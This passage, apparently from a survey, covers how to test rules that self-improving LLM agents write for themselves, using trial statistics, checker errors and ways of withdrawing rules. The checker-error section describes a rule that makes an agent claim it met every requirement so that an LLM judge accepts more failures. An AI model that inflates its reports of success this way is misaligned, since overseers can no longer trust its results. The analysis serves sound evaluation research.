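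A skill may help less when the agent has to find it than when the developer supplies it. In *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026), performance fell when agents had to decide which skills to load, and fell further when they had to search a collection of 34,000 skills. A trial should therefore deliver a rule the same way the agent will receive it later.

### Trying one rule on 20 tasks

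Suppose a shopping agent proposes the rule "Open the full order history before answering any question about orders." A developer runs the agent on 20 tasks, once with the rule and once without, keeping everything else the same.

| Kind of task | Passes both times | Passes only with the rule | Passes only without it | Fails both times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about first purchases or totals (10) | 3 | 4 | 0 | 3 |
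| Other questions about orders (5) | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Tasks solved before (5) | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| All 20 | 9 | 4 | 2 | 5 |

The agent passes 13 of 20 tasks with the rule and 11 without it, a gain of 10 points. The result is the same both times on 14 tasks, so only the other six distinguish the two versions. Four of these pass only with the rule, and two pass only without it. If the rule had no effect, each of the six would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least this favourable to the rule would occur 34% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from about −14 to +34 points.

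The total also doesn't show that all four gains came on the kind of question that inspired the rule, while both losses came on other kinds. Perhaps the agent lost those two because it ran out of steps while paging through old orders to find the status of the latest one. The developer could narrow the rule to questions about first purchases and totals, but should test the new version on fresh tasks, because the change is based on the old results.

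### How chance can hide harm or imitate a gain

Agents often get different results on the same task, and the fragility study shows that this variation can affect whole benchmarks. Suppose an agent passes each of 20 tasks half the time, and a proposed rule has no effect. If each task is run once with the rule and once without, the rule will still appear to raise the success rate by at least 10 points about 32% of the time. In the same trial, a rule that lowers the success rate from 50% to 40% will appear harmless or helpful nearly a third of the time.

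Running each version five times on every task would reduce the chance of missing that harm to about 9%. But more runs on the same 20 tasks can't show how the rule affects other kinds of task.

Random variation can also make a strict gate reject good rules. If an agent fails one run in 20 by chance, then about 54% of the time a harmless rule will appear to cause at least one new failure across 16 cases. FGSE reduces this problem by repeating runs and, where possible, giving both versions the same random seed, the number that controls their random choices.

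Other differences between the two runs can also mislead a developer. *Designer-RSI* (2026), which tests skills for a graphic design agent, gives both versions the same images and starting document and runs them in the same batch. A model compares the two designs, in both orders, instead of scoring each one, because its absolute scores drift over time. More test cases are also useful for skills that will run many times. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026) tests robot skills over 100 episodes, but notes that even 95 passes give a lower confidence limit of only 88.8% on the success rate.

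### Errors inherited from the checker

If a rule changes how often the checker makes mistakes, the pass rate can rise without the agent's work improving, and more runs will only make the false gain look more certain. Suppose an agent succeeds half the time, and its checker accepts 25% of failures and rejects 10% of successes. The agent then passes 57.5% of the time. A new rule tells it to end every reply by confirming that it met each requirement. The agent's work doesn't improve, but the checker now accepts 45% of its failures, so the pass rate rises to 67.5%.

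The same thing can happen in ASI, where the judge that accepted the original attempt also judges the test of the skill. When Tang and colleagues replaced FGSE's programs with an LLM judge, the share of harmful updates rose from 3.6% to 9.4%, and the WebArena score fell from 39.8% to 36.7%.

Fixed programs can also reject a reasonable rule. In one SkillsBench task, a model-written skill assumed that a 3D scan used millimetres, and the agent failed because its answer for the object's mass differed from the expected value by a factor of about a thousand. Ten days after the runs, the maintainers changed the checker to accept millimetres as well. A developer should therefore have people check some of the trial's verdicts, especially on tasks where the rule changed the result.

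### Recording the evidence and withdrawing a rule

If a developer later finds that a verdict was wrong, they need to know which rules came from it. WebArena's evaluator, for example, wrongly rejected "$0.00", and the model then wrote a rule about searching other accounts for missing purchases. A useful record would link that rule to the original trajectory, the verdict, the version of the checker and any trials of the rule. After correcting the evaluator, the developer could find and withdraw the rule. *Closing the Feedback Loop* (2026) objects to storing only a confidence score because the system can't reconstruct why the score dropped.

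FGSE keeps the test cases and results for each rule it accepts. It also checks whether the expected result occurs when the agent uses the rule, and stops retrieving a rule after too many violations. Without this monitoring, the violation rate rose from 3.1% to 10.6%. But the monitoring catches only failures the checker can detect, and it doesn't trace a rule back to a verdict that someone has overturned.

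The closest test of that kind of withdrawal is in *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which presents Tether. The agent in the paper publishes software and remembers which items have passed a security check. A library's pass may depend on a signing key, and if someone later revokes the key, the notice names only the key, not the library. When the agent stores a verdict, Tether records what it depends on. Before showing the agent a stored pass, Tether checks those dependencies and marks the pass as unsettled if any of them has failed or has a newer version.

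With an ordinary memory of facts, the agent published 62% of the items that had become unsafe in this way. With Tether, it published 0.3% and needed 37% fewer checks than an agent that verified everything. Discarding every stored verdict after any failure was as safe as Tether but required 32% more checks. When the agent learned about the dependencies in a different session from the verdict, Tether missed more of them, and the agent published between 9.4% and 22.1% of the unsafe items.

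Tether's experiments withdraw only stored verdicts, not rules. Rules are harder to withdraw because a model may derive one from several episodes, and losing one of five supporting verdicts doesn't make the rule wrong. Retesting the rule would make more sense than deleting it automatically. The model may also fail to list every episode it relied on. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) warns that a memory's citations may cover only part of the history that supports it. Even after a complete withdrawal, the model could reproduce the error from the old trajectories.

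Researchers have tested narrowing rules, monitoring them and trying them out before storing them, but the evidence for FGSE's full combination comes from one paper. Withdrawing a distilled rule because its source verdict was overturned is still mostly a proposal. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of persistent memory, found that rollback was the rarest stage in the work it reviewed. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) likewise says future systems need to check whether a lesson transfers before giving it wider authority, but does not present this check as an established defence.
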